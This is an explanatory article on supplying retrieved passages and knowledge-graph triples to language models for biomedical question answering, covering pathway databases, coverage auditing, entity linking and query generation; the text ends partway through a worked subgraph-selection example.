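# Retrieval and Knowledge Graphs in Prompts for Scientific Question Answering: Gains, Limits and Database Coverage

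## How retrieved knowledge reaches a language model

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program fetches material from an outside source and adds it to the prompt, the text that a language model receives, before the model answers a question. The material can be passages from research papers or entries from a database of linked facts, such as a map of the signals that pass through a cell. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) named the method in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They joined a text generator to a searchable index of Wikipedia, and could update the system's knowledge by replacing the index.

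Researchers measure the benefit of retrieval against an unaided language model, which answers only from what it learned in training. Many commercial chatbots now search the web routinely, so the unaided model serves mainly as a test condition.

### What a model retains from training

A language model learns by predicting the next word in a very large body of text. Each error leads to an adjustment of the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, and these come to store facts as a by-product. The number of facts they can store is limited. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, cites estimates of two to four bits of factual knowledge per parameter and points out that arbitrary facts are hard to compress. For example, even if a model can narrow a university's founding to the last five centuries, storing the exact year still takes about nine bits. On Li's benchmark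 of 1,400 questions graded by obscurity, accuracy rose with the logarithm of parameter count. Newer models did no measurably better than older ones of the same size, although reasoning skill per parameter has improved quickly.

Language models are least accurate on rare facts. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) matched questions to the training documents that mention the same entities, and found that accuracy rose with the number of such documents. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the strongest models have stored many rare facts but often fail to recall them. It tested whether 13 models could complete a fact when given the Wikipedia text leading up to it, then asked them ordinary questions about the same fact. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro could complete 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 26–34% directly.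 Between the most-read and least-read pages, the share of facts Gemini 3 Pro had stored differed by 5 points, while the share it could recall differed by 21. Letting the strongest models reason before answering recovered 40–65% of the facts they had stored but failed to recall.

Wikipedia facts are fairly prominent, so this result is compatible with Li's finding that even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters could not reliably name the field and one real work of a computer scientist with 10 to 50 citations. Much of science is at least that obscure. The Wikipedia result does suggest that retrieval can work partly as a reminder. *Parametric Knowledge is Not All You Need* (2026) describes a system that adds a document from the model's training data to the prompt, which substantially improves results on questions for which the model had seen few related documents.

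The same weakness appears in biology and medicine. *SciHorizon-Gene* (Huang, Long and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built from records of more than 190,000 human genes, and reports that performance varies markedly with how much a gene has been studied. Models often invented descriptions of sparsely annotated genes, and gave incomplete lists when a question had several right answers. In *Fact or Guesswork?* (2025), a test of single medical facts, accuracy on signs and symptoms was only 0.41. The paper attributes this mainly to rare entries such as swallow syncope (fainting on swallowing).

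Recent facts pose a simpler problem because developers release a model with a cutoff date and seldom update it afterwards. In *RealFactBench* (2025), GPT-4o, a 2024 model, fact-checked claims from before 2024 with 70.07% accuracy and claims from 2025 with 48.74% accuracy. Models also don't reliably indicate where their knowledge ends. According to *LLMLagBench* (2025), some state a cutoff that is too early and still make up events from long after their real cutoff.

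A model can also store two facts but fail to combine them. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, trained small models on biographies of 100,000 invented people. The models answered questions about a single fact, such as a person's birthday, with about 97% accuracy, but scored about 1% on two-step questions built from the same facts, such as the birthday of a person's closest friend. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, traced a mechanism for this kind of failure in an eight-layer model trained on symbols. The lower layers correctly identify the intermediate entity. The upper layers must then look up a fact about it, but if that fact appeared in training only on its own, they have learned only to turn a finished answer into output.

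Large models do better, but still not well. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (Greenblatt, 2026) tested models on general-knowledge questions that they had to answer immediately, such as which element has an atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death. Gemini 3 Pro got 60% of two-step and 34% of three-step questions right, and every model was at or near chance on four steps. Models do better when they write out the intermediate steps or have the facts in the prompt. When Greenblatt put a lookup table for each step in the prompt and repeated it, Claude Opus 4.5 made no mistakes on two or three steps. That task needs only string matching, so it is a best case for retrieval, but it shows why it is useful to have the whole chain in the prompt.

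### Triples, hops and pathways

A knowledge graph is a database of entities joined by labelled relations. Its unit is the triple: a head entity, a relation and a tail entity. Fonseka and Jha (2026), in *Repair Before Reinforce*, give the example (metoclopramide, treats, gastroparesis), where the head is a drug and the tail a stomach disorder. In their notation a graph of N triples is the set

G = {(h₁, r₁, t₁), …, (h_N, r_N, t_N)}.

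A hop is one step along a relation from an entity to its neighbour, and a connected path of L triples can support an L-hop question. A subgraph is the part of the graph that a program selects for one question. RAG that supplies triples or paths from a knowledge graph is called graph-augmented prompting, or KG-RAG in many papers.

A pathway graph is a knowledge graph of the steps in a cell process. In each step, one molecule activates another, inhibits it, or turns into it. Here is an invented pathway of four triples.

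- (hormone H, activates, receptor R)
- (receptor R, inhibits, enzyme K)
- (enzyme K, inhibits, factor T)
- (factor T, activates, gene G)

Nothing in the list links H to G directly, but the effect can be worked out from the signs along the path. If each activation counts as +1 and each inhibition as −1, the product is (+1)(−1)(−1)(+1) = +1, so the hormone raises the gene's activity by indirectly suppressing an inhibitor. This rule holds for a single unbranched chain. When two branches reach the same gene with opposite signs, the net effect depends on their relative strength, which bare triples do not record.

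### What triples and passages can hold

Suppose a paper reports the same biology like this: "In liver cells, 10 nanomolar of hormone H raised the activity of gene G within six hours in three of four cultures. Cells lacking enzyme K showed no such rise."

| Information | Passage | Four triples |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | H acts on G; the place of K is unclear | Given for every link |
| Sign | H raises G; no sign for K | Given for every link |
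| Order of steps | Absent, as are R and T | H, R, K, T, G |
| Cell type | Liver cells | Absent |
| Dose and timing | 10 nanomolar, six hours | Absent |
| Strength of evidence | Three of four cultures | Absent |

A reader who has only the passage will probably infer, wrongly, from its second sentence that K helps the hormone switch the gene on. According to the triples, K represses the gene, and cells without K show no rise because that repression is already absent. A reader who has only the triples could apply the pathway to nerve cells, where it may not exist, and would not know that one culture in four failed to respond.

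Huang, Bu and colleagues (2025), in *How to Mitigate Information Loss in Knowledge Graphs for GraphRAG*, describe two ways software can lose information when it converts text into triples. It can miss a triple altogether ("information sparsity") or extract the triple without its qualifications ("context loss"). To remedy context loss, they attach to each triple the closest-matching sentence from its source documents. Fonseka and Jha instead attach other triples from the same stretch of text, and use the enriched set to train a model. A graph can also store details on the relation itself. Soman, Rose and colleagues (2024), in *Biomedical knowledge graph-optimized prompt generation for large language models*, retrieve each link with its source and, where available, a p-value (a measure of how easily chance alone could produce the result). The contrast in the table therefore reflects habit more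 than necessity, although every added detail lengthens the prompt.

### Three kinds of scientific question

Some questions, such as "What does enzyme K inhibit?", can be answered with one fact from a single triple or sentence. The difficulty is finding the right triple or sentence, or all of them when several answers are correct.

Other questions require a chain of triples. Answering what hormone H does to gene G takes all four triples in order, including three entities that the question never names. Kim, Abdulle and Wu (2025), in *BioHopR*, call such an intermediate entity a bridge. If a question asks for a disease treated by a drug that has a given side effect, the drug is the bridge. OpenAI's o3-mini, unaided, had a precision of 37.93% on their one-hop questions and 14.57% on their two-hop questions. The size of that drop is somewhat suspect because all three OpenAI models in the test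 scored exactly 14.57% on the two-hop questions, which looks more like a scoring artefact than equal ability.

The hardest kind of question asks for the effect of an intervention. If a drug blocks receptor R, enzyme K stays active, and gene G stays low even when the hormone is present. If a drug blocks enzyme K instead, gene G rises even without the hormone. The two drugs cut the same chain but have opposite effects, so answering requires both finding the path and working out what each remaining part does after the cut. The second prediction also assumes that factor T is active unless something restrains it, which is not in any of the listed triples. Real cases have the same form. In *BioMaze*, a benchmark of pathway questions, Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2025) describe how blocking one receptor in taste cells reduces calcium release inside Type II taste cells, which weakens the release of the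 signalling molecule ATP and so dulls the response of the sensory nerve fibres.

### From question to answer

Retrieval starts with choosing a source, before anyone asks a question. Even the best search can't find an explanation of a signalling pathway in a graph that covers only drugs and diseases.

The system first has to find the entities in a question and match them to entries in the source. This can be difficult because one gene may have several names. Soman and colleagues use one language model to pick out the disease in a question, and then compare its name numerically with the names of all the diseases in their graph. After matching, the system may fetch everything at once, or it may browse, with the model deciding after each result where to look next. For the question about H and G, a search could start at H and follow relations until it reached G.

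The system then writes the prompt. Soman and colleagues discard the triples least similar to the question and turn the rest into rough sentences, so that (hypertension, ASSOCIATES, VHL) becomes "disease hypertension associates Gene VHL". The model answers from the question and this added text. Finally, a person or a program compares each step of the answer with the evidence in the prompt and, when the stakes are high enough, follows the links back to their sources.

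### Where a needed fact can go missing

If the database lacks the third triple, (enzyme K, inhibits, factor T), the pathway splits in two and no search can connect H to G. Coverage is the share of questions for which the knowledge base holds every fact the answer needs, so this one missing entry leaves the question uncovered. The model may still answer correctly from memory. On a set of general-knowledge questions, Lewis and colleagues' system was right 11.8% of the time when no retrieved document contained the answer.

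The triple may instead be in the database but never reach the prompt, which is a retrieval failure. A search that goes one hop from H and one hop back from G returns the first and last triples but misses the middle one. The answer is then likely to leave out a step or branch that decides the outcome, an error called an omission.

The model can still fail when the triple is in the prompt. It may overlook the triple among hundreds of less relevant entries, a problem called context dilution. Or its reasoning may be faulty, as when it uses all four triples but concludes that two inhibitions add up to a stronger inhibition.

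A missing database entry, a failed search and a reasoning error can all produce the same wrong statement about gene G. To test the reasoning separately, researchers skip the search, put the needed facts (called oracle evidence) in the prompt by hand, and ask the question again.

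## Choosing a knowledge base and measuring its coverage

The best knowledge base for a project is the one that contains the facts needed to answer its questions. Size is a poor guide to this, because a graph with a billion links can lack a pathway that appears in a collection of a few hundred hand-drawn maps. Knowing what each kind of source records and how entries get into it helps, but only a test with real questions shows how much of the needed information it contains.

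### Curated pathway databases

Three widely used databases of cell pathways depend on curators, specialists who read papers and enter the findings by hand. KEGG, a Japanese project that began in 1995, presents these findings as maps, and Zhao and colleagues used it to build the graph for BioMaze. Reactome concentrates on human biology and records each reaction's inputs, outputs, catalysts, regulators and location in the cell. WikiPathways accepts pathways from any researcher and checks them automatically, with human review where necessary.

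The figures below come from KEGG's *Current Statistics* (2026), *Eight quick tips for using the reactome knowledgebase* (Li, Milacic and colleagues, 2026) and *WikiPathways 2024* (Agrawal, Balcı and colleagues, 2023). KEGG's growth rate comes from comparing its 2026 figures with *Current Statistics* (2024), which listed 571 maps.

| | KEGG | Reactome | WikiPathways |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of figures | June 2026 | June 2026 | November 2023 |
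| Size | 586 pathway maps | 16,423 reactions | 1,913 pathways, 866 of them human |
| Organisms | 11,763 | Human, with inferred pathways for 14 others | 27 |
| Updates | About seven new maps a year | New release every quarter | New release every month |

A knowledge base can have regular releases and still grow slowly. In April 2026, WikiPathways reported two new pathways and 71 edits by seven contributors over the preceding month. Up to 2023, it had added an average of 84 pathways a year, or seven a month.

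Reactome includes 11,694 of an estimated 20,533 human proteins, or 57%. KEGG groups the proteins of all species by function, and 14,428 of its 27,559 groups (52%) link to a pathway map, according to its *Current statistics (2026/2/17)*. Both percentages somewhat overstate coverage, because a protein counts as present even if the database records only one of its many roles.

The main argument for curated databases is that their entries are reliable. Reactome's curators look for at least two independent expert sources for each reaction where they can. *The Reactome Knowledgebase 2026* (Ragueneau, Gong and colleagues, 2025) describes a search of nearly 40,000 references that found 62 retracted papers. As a result, Reactome removed only 18 of its roughly 15,600 reactions and revised 66 others. Curated pathways also give the direction of each step, which matters for questions about interventions.

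### Merged graphs and live access

Some questions require facts from several databases. For example, to find which pathways diabetes drugs affect, a program must look up which drugs treat diabetes, which genes they act on and which pathways those genes belong to. A merged graph copies the databases into one and joins the entries that refer to the same thing.

*Open Biomedical Knowledge Graphs at Scale* (Mandarapu and Kunkunuru, 2026) gives the sizes of two well-known merged graphs. Hetionet combines 29 sources into 47,000 entities and 2.25 million links, but it dates from 2017 and has no process for updates. PrimeKG, from 2023, combines 20 sources into 129,000 entities and 8 million links, and is mainly for matching drugs with diseases. SPOKE, which Soman and colleagues searched, is also a merged graph. The Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), from the US National Library of Medicine,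 links the names that different medical vocabularies give to the same concept, so it is useful for finding synonyms even when the facts come from elsewhere.

Merging databases raises coverage. In late 2023, *PathDIP 5* combined the curated pathways of 12 databases and covered 14,046 human genes. Reactome alone had about 11,100 human proteins at the time. Predictions based on protein interactions placed another 3,236 genes in pathways, but a prompt that includes these should label them as predictions.

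Merging can also introduce errors. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru, who develop the database software they tested, loaded 22 biomedical graphs and two sets of synthetic patient records into one store with 328 million entities and 1.44 billion links. They joined only entries that shared a formal identifier, such as a protein's accession number. When they also let the software match entries by gene name, it collapsed 475,090 of 618,093 protein entries into others, because corresponding genes in many species have the same name. A prompt written from such a graph could present a finding about a mouse protein as a fact about the human one.

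Converting a database into a graph can also lose detail. The pathway part of their collection draws on Reactome and four other sources, but none of its nine link types records that one protein activates or inhibits another. Two proteins can only "interact", and the "regulates" link joins terms in a vocabulary of gene functions. This graph could connect hormone H to gene G in the earlier example, but not show whether the hormone raises or lowers the gene's activity. It also contains 9,988 reactions, far fewer than Reactome lists, so the conversion probably dropped many.

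Even this very large store had gaps. Of 81 test queries that crossed subject areas, 62 returned results, two timed out and 17 returned nothing because the sources lacked the data. On a later set of 200 queries, 195 passed. Results like these depend heavily on who writes the queries, and a query that returns some rows may still miss others.

A program can also leave the data where they are and query each source when a question arrives (federated access). The answers then reflect the latest release of every source, and nobody has to maintain a copy. But the program must handle each source's query language and naming rules, and it depends on all of them being online. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru used copies instead. Li and colleagues recommend that anyone who does so note the Reactome release number and check which version a third-party resource contains, since quarterly changes can alter results.

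### Literature collections and graphs extracted from text

Research papers contain far more than any curated database, including the doses, cell types and exceptions that triples often omit. Europe PMC, a free search engine for the life sciences, holds 11.9 million full-text articles, 40.7 million abstracts and 1.2 million preprint records, according to *EMBL AI Librarian* (2026). The paper's program turns a question into up to seven searches of Europe PMC and returns the most relevant sentences. It needs several searches because a paper indexed under the gene symbol TP53 may not turn up in a search for the protein name p53.

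Searching the live collection keeps the evidence current and avoids the need to store a private index, which takes up about 744 gigabytes for OpenScholar, a comparable system. But the steps of a pathway may be spread over several papers, none of which gives the whole chain. For many papers, only the abstract is freely available, and the decisive detail is often in the body of the paper.

Pathway diagrams in papers include many genes that curators have not yet added to pathway databases. Agrawal and colleagues used image recognition to read 71,423 published diagrams and found 18,383 different human genes, far more than WikiPathways, Reactome and KEGG contain together. The software identifies names but not the arrows between them. By late 2023 the project had turned only about two dozen diagrams into complete pathway models.

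A language model can also extract the triples from the papers. This is quick, works for fields that have no curated database, and can draw on very recent documents. The quality of the graph then depends on the extraction.

Nishida, Munne and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting GraphRAG*, measured how much this matters. They used 1,500 biomedical abstracts in which annotators had marked which chemicals induce which diseases, and 4,051 Wikipedia articles with similar markings. They built a graph from each set's human annotations and generated 384 questions from each graph, such as which chemicals cause diseases that a given drug also causes. They then rebuilt each graph automatically from the same texts and asked the same questions. GPT-4o answered the questions and was scored on the share of the correct answers it named.

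On the biomedical questions, the best configuration scored 56.7% with hand-annotated triples and 28.0% with triples extracted by GPT-4o-mini. On the Wikipedia questions, the same change lowered the score from 26.7% to 21.1%. The team also trained a chain of small models on annotated examples to extract triples. In a weaker configuration run with all three graphs, the biomedical scores were 33.5% with hand-annotated triples, 23.6% with triples from the trained models and 16.9% with triples from GPT-4o-mini.

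A more complete set of relations did not lead to better answers. GPT-4o-mini detected 90.2% of the chemical–disease relations in a test set, compared with 70.2% for the trained models, but only 38.2% of the relations it produced were correct, compared with 66.0% for the trained models. False triples take up prompt space that true ones could use, so a graph's accuracy can limit the answers as much as its coverage. GPT-4o-mini also missed more of the chemical and disease names, which probably explains part of the difference. It is a small model from 2024, and current models should extract triples more accurately.

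Other steps besides extraction also limited the scores. The best configuration grouped each entity with its immediate neighbours and listed their triples in a fixed template. Dividing the graph into larger clusters reduced the biomedical score from 56.7% to 24.4%, and having a language model summarise the groups reduced it to 33.5%, because the summaries left facts out. The hand-annotated graph contained every answer, since the questions came from it, but the system still named little more than half of them. Part of the reason is that the two-hop questions had about 40 correct answers each, while the prompt had room for ten short chunks of text.

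Models can also build an ontology, a formal description of the concepts, relations and rules in a field. In *AutoOntologyBench*, Shao, Xiao and colleagues (2026) had nine models build ontologies for tasks in seven domains, including biology and chemistry. Adding a model-built ontology to retrieval raised task success by 6.1 points, but using one derived from expert rules raised it by another 13.0 points. Those expert rules also determined the correct answers, so the higher score is more an upper limit than a result to expect from a realistic alternative.

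### Why entries are missing

Curation is slow. In *BioGraphia* (Xu, Jo and colleagues, 2025), 15 annotators with biomedical training turned abstracts into pathway graphs, averaging 38 minutes per task by hand and 21 minutes when a language model supplied a draft. Reactome gained 482 human proteins in the two years to September 2025 (Ragueneau and colleagues). At that rate, adding the roughly 8,800 still missing would take about 37 years. Faster curation could not add them all, though, because many have no known pathway.

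*From prior knowledge to data-informed models*, a review of methods for modelling cell networks, cites an estimate that Pathway Commons, which aggregates pathway databases, covers only 1–3% of the biomedical literature. This does not mean that 97% of known facts are missing, because many papers report the same finding and Reactome deliberately cites a small set of authoritative publications for each process.

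Other gaps reflect what scientists choose to study. Reactome's team runs a separate website that predicts pathways for "dark" proteins, which are so little studied that the curated database does not contain them. SciHorizon-Gene showed that language models are also weakest on such genes, so the database tends to have the least information about the genes on which unaided models perform worst.

Research history affects bacterial databases too. *Assessment of the impact of manual curation in BioCyc* (Caspi, Wilson-Mortier and colleagues, 2026) examined ten bacterial genomes in which curators had revised the output of annotation software. For a typical genome, 62% of the protein names that curators changed reflected a change in the protein's assigned function, while the rest were stylistic edits. The figure was 27% for *Helicobacter pylori*, which researchers have studied intensively since its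 sequencing in 1997, because earlier teams had already corrected many of the errors.

Curators assigned a new or different function to about 13% of proteins across the ten genomes. Some of these proteins had no assigned function ("hypothetical protein"), and others had the wrong one. In *Lactiplantibacillus plantarum*, a bacterium used in industry, curators removed 74 of the 206 pathways the software had predicted and added 69. Each genome took between one month and one year of a person's work, and most genomes in BioCyc's wider collection have not been curated this way.

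A database can also lack an entry because its schema, the set of entity and relation types it allows, has no place for the fact. For example, a drug might prevent enzyme K from inhibiting factor T, but only in liver cells. A plain triple joins two entities, so it cannot represent the drug's effect on another relation, and it has no field for the cell type. Xu and colleagues added a field for context, such as a cell type or disease, to their annotation format. Reactome sometimes uses a single event, such as one step from a gene to its messenger RNA, to represent a process that it describes in full elsewhere. It also marks steps that scientists know occur but have not worked out, such as a cut by an unidentified enzyme, and more curation cannot supply the missing details.

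Some facts are missing from a database because they fall outside its scope. *EHMN 2026*, a model of human metabolism, includes 159 reactions that Reactome lacks for this reason, although their genes are known and biochemists have confirmed that the reactions occur in humans.

Negative results are the hardest to find. Researchers often leave them unpublished, and most graphs could not store them anyway. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru's pathway and drug graphs have twelve link types in total, none of which can record that a drug failed to affect a gene.

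### The open-world assumption

With so many causes of missing entries, a program should not treat an absent entry as evidence that the relation is false. Under the closed-world assumption, every triple that is not in the graph G counts as false. Under the open-world assumption it counts as unknown:

(h, r, t) ∉ G does not imply that (h, r, t) is false.

If a search for inhibitors of enzyme K returns nothing, the model can justifiably say only that the graph records none. To say that none exists, it would need positive evidence, such as a screen of many compounds that found no inhibitor. ProClaim-eval, a benchmark in *EMBL AI Librarian*, makes the same distinction. It contains 419 claims about interactions between proteins, and the system must decide whether the literature supports each claim, refutes it or leaves it uncertain.

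A question's wording can introduce the closed-world assumption without anyone noticing. "How many drugs inhibit enzyme K?" and "Which of these genes does the hormone not affect?" both rely on a complete list. The assumption is safe when the list is complete, as with a regulator's own register of approved drugs, but it is almost never safe for cell pathways.

The assumption also affects how researchers score answers. Nishida and colleagues counted how many of the listed answers GPT-4o named but did not penalise additional ones, because a chemical missing from the graph may still cause the disease. A benchmark that takes its answer key from a graph and penalises extra answers can mark a correct answer as wrong.

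### Auditing coverage

A team can estimate coverage before it builds anything else by checking a sample of questions directly against the database. It should not use its own retrieval system for these checks, because it would then count failed searches as missing facts.

1. Draw the questions at random from those that users actually ask, or collect them from the scientists who will use the system. Questions generated from the database itself will always appear fully covered.
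2. Have a specialist write down the triples that each question needs, with direction and sign, before anyone looks at the database. If two different paths would both justify the answer, list both and accept either.
3. Look up each entity under every synonym, symbol and identifier, and check whether the database records the fact for a protein family or complex instead of the single protein. Search for each relation in both directions, because "K inhibits T" may appear as "T is inhibited by K".
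4. Count entities, relations and whole paths separately, and record the database release.

Entity coverage is the share of the needed entities that the database contains, and relation coverage is the share of the needed triples. Whole-path coverage, or simply coverage, is the share of questions for which every triple is present. If question i needs the set of triples Fᵢ, then for n questions

whole-path coverage = (number of questions with Fᵢ ⊆ G) / n.

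The three counts point to different problems. If the entities are missing, the database probably covers the wrong subject. If the entities are there but the relations are missing, curators may not have added those findings yet, or the schema may not allow those relations.

The choice of denominator can change measured coverage a great deal. In *EHMN 2026*, 34.9% of the 22,642 reactions have a Reactome identifier. But thousands of these are bookkeeping entries that move substances in and out of the model, and among the 12,969 curated metabolic reactions the share is 61%. An auditor should therefore decide what counts as a needed fact before looking anything up.

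Here is an audit with invented figures, for illustration only. The 100 questions need 340 entities, of which the database contains 323 (95%).

| Type of question | Questions | Triples needed | Triples found | Questions fully covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single fact | 40 | 40 | 34 | 34 |
| Chain of three triples | 40 | 120 | 95 | 20 |
| Intervention on a four-triple path | 20 | 80 | 63 | 6 |
| All | 100 | 240 | 192 | 60 |

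The database has 95% of the entities and 80% of the triples, but it fully covers only 60% of the questions, because a single missing triple leaves a chain incomplete. A team that checked only whether its proteins were in the database would have greatly overestimated its coverage. The uncovered questions are also mostly the harder ones, and how much they lower accuracy depends on how many the model can answer from memory.

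Since 100 questions are only a sample, the result needs a margin of error. The Wilson interval, a standard method for proportions, uses the observed share p, the sample size n and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.6 and n = 100, this gives (0.619 ± 0.098) / 1.038, or about 50% to 69%. If the team audited 400 questions and again found 60% covered, the interval would shrink to about 55% to 65%. Six of the 20 intervention questions are covered, which gives an interval of 15% to 52%. A team that cares mainly about interventions would need to sample many more intervention questions.

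To see how much a second database would add, the team should run the same questions against both databases and count those that only one covers. If each covers 60 of 100 questions, they may cover the same 60, in which case merging them adds no coverage, or they may cover all 100 between them.

The interval accounts only for sampling error. The auditor can also underestimate coverage by missing synonyms, or overestimate it by counting false triples. The auditor should therefore check some of the triples found against the original papers, not just against another database. Caspi and colleagues describe an enzyme that releases urea, but almost every database listed it as releasing ammonia because they had copied the error from one another.

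## Retrieving evidence and writing it into the prompt

An audit shows which facts a database holds, but for each question the system must still find the right ones and present them to the model. Each step has several methods, which differ widely in how much computation they need. That depends mainly on how many times the system runs a language model (model calls) and how much text the model reads. Developers measure that text in tokens, the word fragments that models divide it into. An English word averages about one and a third tokens.

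### Linking names to database entries

Databases usually identify an entity by a code, while scientists use the name customary in their field. The protein that many biochemists call beta-globin has the official name "hemoglobin subunit beta" and the code P68871 in UniProt, a large public protein database. Its gene has the symbol HBB. If a question mentions beta-globin and the graph uses gene symbols, a search for the exact name finds nothing. Entity linking matches the name in the question to the right entry.

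Conversely, one name can belong to several entities. PSA usually means prostate-specific antigen, whose gene is KLK3, but it can also mean puromycin-sensitive aminopeptidase, whose gene is NPEPPS. A person reading a question about prostate cancer would know which one is meant, but a lookup table cannot use that context.

Entity linking typically begins with a language model that picks out the names in the question. The program looks up each name in a table of synonyms. If it finds no exact match, it compares embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a small language model computes from a text, such that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual measure of how close two embeddings a and b are is the cosine of the angle between them:

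cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

It equals 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and is near 0 when they are unrelated.

Soman and colleagues compared disease names using embeddings of 384 numbers, and their program chose the right entry in SPOKE 99.7% of the time. If the language model found no disease in a question, the program took the five diseases closest to the question as a whole. The program can link only diseases, so it can't start from a gene or a drug.

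They also compared their embedding-based system with one that wrote database queries using names exactly as they appeared in the question. On 100 questions, the query-writing system retrieved the right facts 75% of the time. When they changed the names to lower case, its score fell to zero, while the embedding-based system stayed at 97%. A search that ignores capitalization would have prevented this failure, so the result supports careful linking more than it counts against queries.

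Embeddings can confuse genes or proteins with similar names, which often differ by a single character. Interleukin-1 alpha and interleukin-1 beta, for example, are different proteins. It is therefore safer to try the synonym table first and use embeddings only when it fails. A program can also postpone choosing an entry. Ma, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Worry About Quality*, keep the three entries that share the most words with the name in the question, then use later steps to determine which one has the relations the question asks about.

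### Searching by similarity

The simplest form of retrieval applies the same comparison to whole passages.

1. Before any questions arrive, the program divides the documents into passages and stores an embedding of each one.
2. When a question arrives, it computes the question's embedding.
3. It ranks the passages by cosine similarity to the question and puts the top k in the prompt.

This works for triples too, once a program has turned them into sentences. *KRAGEN* (Matsumoto, Moran and colleagues, 2024) did this with a graph of Alzheimer's disease. It comb ​ined embeddings with keyword search, which is useful when a question depends on an exact gene symbol. It also used a language model to divide complex questions into parts. For "Which drugs bind to the genes APOE and PLAU?", the system searches separately for drugs that bind APOE and drugs that bind PLAU, then combines the results. A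 single search with the original question returned many irrelevant triples.

Similarity search works well for single facts because the question and the triple that answers it tend to share words, as "What does enzyme K inhibit?" does with (enzyme K, inhibits, factor T). Similarity search works much less well for chains of triples. The question "What does hormone H do to gene G?" shares a name with the first and last triples of the invented pathway but nothing with the two in the middle, so those two rank no higher than thousands of other triples about receptors and enzymes. Increasing k may eventually retrieve them, along with many irrelevant ones.

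### Generating a database query

A query language lets a program request exactly the entries that meet a condition. Cypher is the query language of Neo4j and several other graph databases. SPARQL is used for databases, such as UniProt, that follow the web's standard format for triples. In text-to-query retrieval, a language model writes the query from the question and a description of the database's schema.

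Pusch and Conrad (2024), in *Combining LLMs and Knowledge Graphs to Reduce Hallucinations in Question Answering*, give an example from a part of PrimeKG that surrounds multiple sclerosis. A user asks which drugs a patient with the disease should not take, and the model writes this Cypher query:

```
MATCH (d:pathway {name:"multiple sclerosis"})-[:contraindication]->(dr:drug)
RETURN dr
```

The query is valid Cypher but has three mistakes. It looks for a pathway called multiple sclerosis, when the graph lists it as a disease. Its arrow runs from the disease to the drug, while the graph stores the link in the other direction. It also requests the whole record for each drug instead of just the name. A checking program compares the query with the graph and repairs all three:

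```
MATCH (d:disease {name:"multiple sclerosis"})<-[:contraindication]-(dr:drug)
RETURN dr.name
```

The database then runs the corrected query, and a model turns the list of names into a sentence.

Some mistakes are much harder to detect because the query runs and returns plausible results. *CypherGuard* (Chen and Ozsoy, 2026) describes a question about how many countries have diplomatic relations with Germany. The graph stores each relationship twice, once in each direction, so a query that ignores direction counts every country twice. The same could happen with a protein database that records "A binds B" and "B binds A" as separate links.

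CypherGuard works in three stages and needs no additional training of the model. First, the model drafts a query using similar solved examples and 14 rules that another model derived from earlier mistakes. One rule is to count each entity only once. A conventional program then corrects anything that conflicts with the schema or with the way the database stores its links. Finally, the system runs the query. If the result is empty, it reverses an arrow in the query and keeps the change only if the new query returns data. If that fails, or if the query causes an error, the model identifies the type of mistake from a list of 32 and rewrites the query.

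On 2,348 questions about seven general-knowledge graphs, the resulting queries returned exactly the right answer 88.50% of the time, about 25 percentage points more than the same model alone. Checking is still worthwhile for a strong model, since even one of these reached only 71.76% without it.

A system for cell pathways should be careful about copying the arrow-reversal step. A drug can be contraindicated for a disease but not the other way round, so the schema determines the correct direction. But either of two proteins may inhibit the other, so the schema doesn't determine the direction. If the question is what enzyme K inhibits and the graph has no answer, a reversed query returns whatever inhibits enzyme K, which answers a different question. An empty result can mean either that the query is wrong or that the fact is missing, so a program that rewrites the query until it gets a result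 will hide gaps in the database.

*SPARQL-LLM* (Smeros, Emonet and colleagues, 2025) describes a comparable system for bioinformatics databases, including UniProt, Bgee (which covers gene expression) and Cellosaurus (cell lines). It uses a public collection of more than 1,000 questions that people have paired with working queries. A model divides the user's question into parts and names the types of entity involved. The program then retrieves the 20 most similar solved examples for each part and the 15 closest schema entries for each type. The model writes a query from these, and a validator checks whether the relations in the query exist for those types of entity. If they don't, the validator returns an error message with valid alternatives and the model tries again, usually no more than three times. A question costs at most one cent. Because the validator only checks queries against the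 schema, a query can pass without matching what the user asked.

Retrieving only the relevant parts of the schema also saves tokens. In Soman and colleagues' comparison, the query-writing system put SPOKE's entire schema in the prompt and used an average of 8,006 tokens per question, compared with 3,693 for their own system.

The great advantage of a query is that it returns every matching entry, however many there are. It is the natural choice for lists and counts, where a search for the top ten triples would cut the answer short. A query can also request a path of unknown length. In Cypher, this one returns every directed route of up to four links from the hormone to the gene:

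```
MATCH p = (h {name:"hormone H"})-[*1..4]->(g {name:"gene G"})
RETURN p
```

In a densely linked graph, such a query may return thousands of routes or run out of time.

### Selecting a connected subgraph

He, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *G-Retriever*, select one small, connected piece of the graph in a single step. Their method starts like a similarity search, ranking entities and links by how closely their text matches the question. The top k entities receive prizes of k, k − 1 and so on down to 1, and all the others receive nothing. Links receive prizes in the same way. The program then looks for the connected subgraph with the highest total prize after subtracting a fixed cost for every link. Mathematicians call this the prize-collecting Steiner tree problem:

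S* = argmax [ Σ prize(n) + Σ prize(e) − C · |E_S| ], over all connected subgraphs S of G

Here n ranges over the entities in S and e over its links, |E_S| is the number of links, and C is the penalty for each link. The prizes favour relevant material, and the penalty keeps the subgraph small. Because S must be connected, it can include entities with no prize.

The invented pathway has five entities in a row: H, R, K, T and G. Suppose the question is "What does hormone H do to enzyme K?" and k is 3. The similarity ranking gives prizes of 3 to H, 2 to K and 1 to G, and none to receptor R or factor T. To keep the arithmetic simple, links have no prizes, and each costs 0.75.

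| Entities kept | Total prize | Cost of links | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| H | 3 | 0 | 3.00 |
| H, R | 3 | 0.75 | 2.25 |
| H, R, K | 5 | 1.50 | **3.50** |
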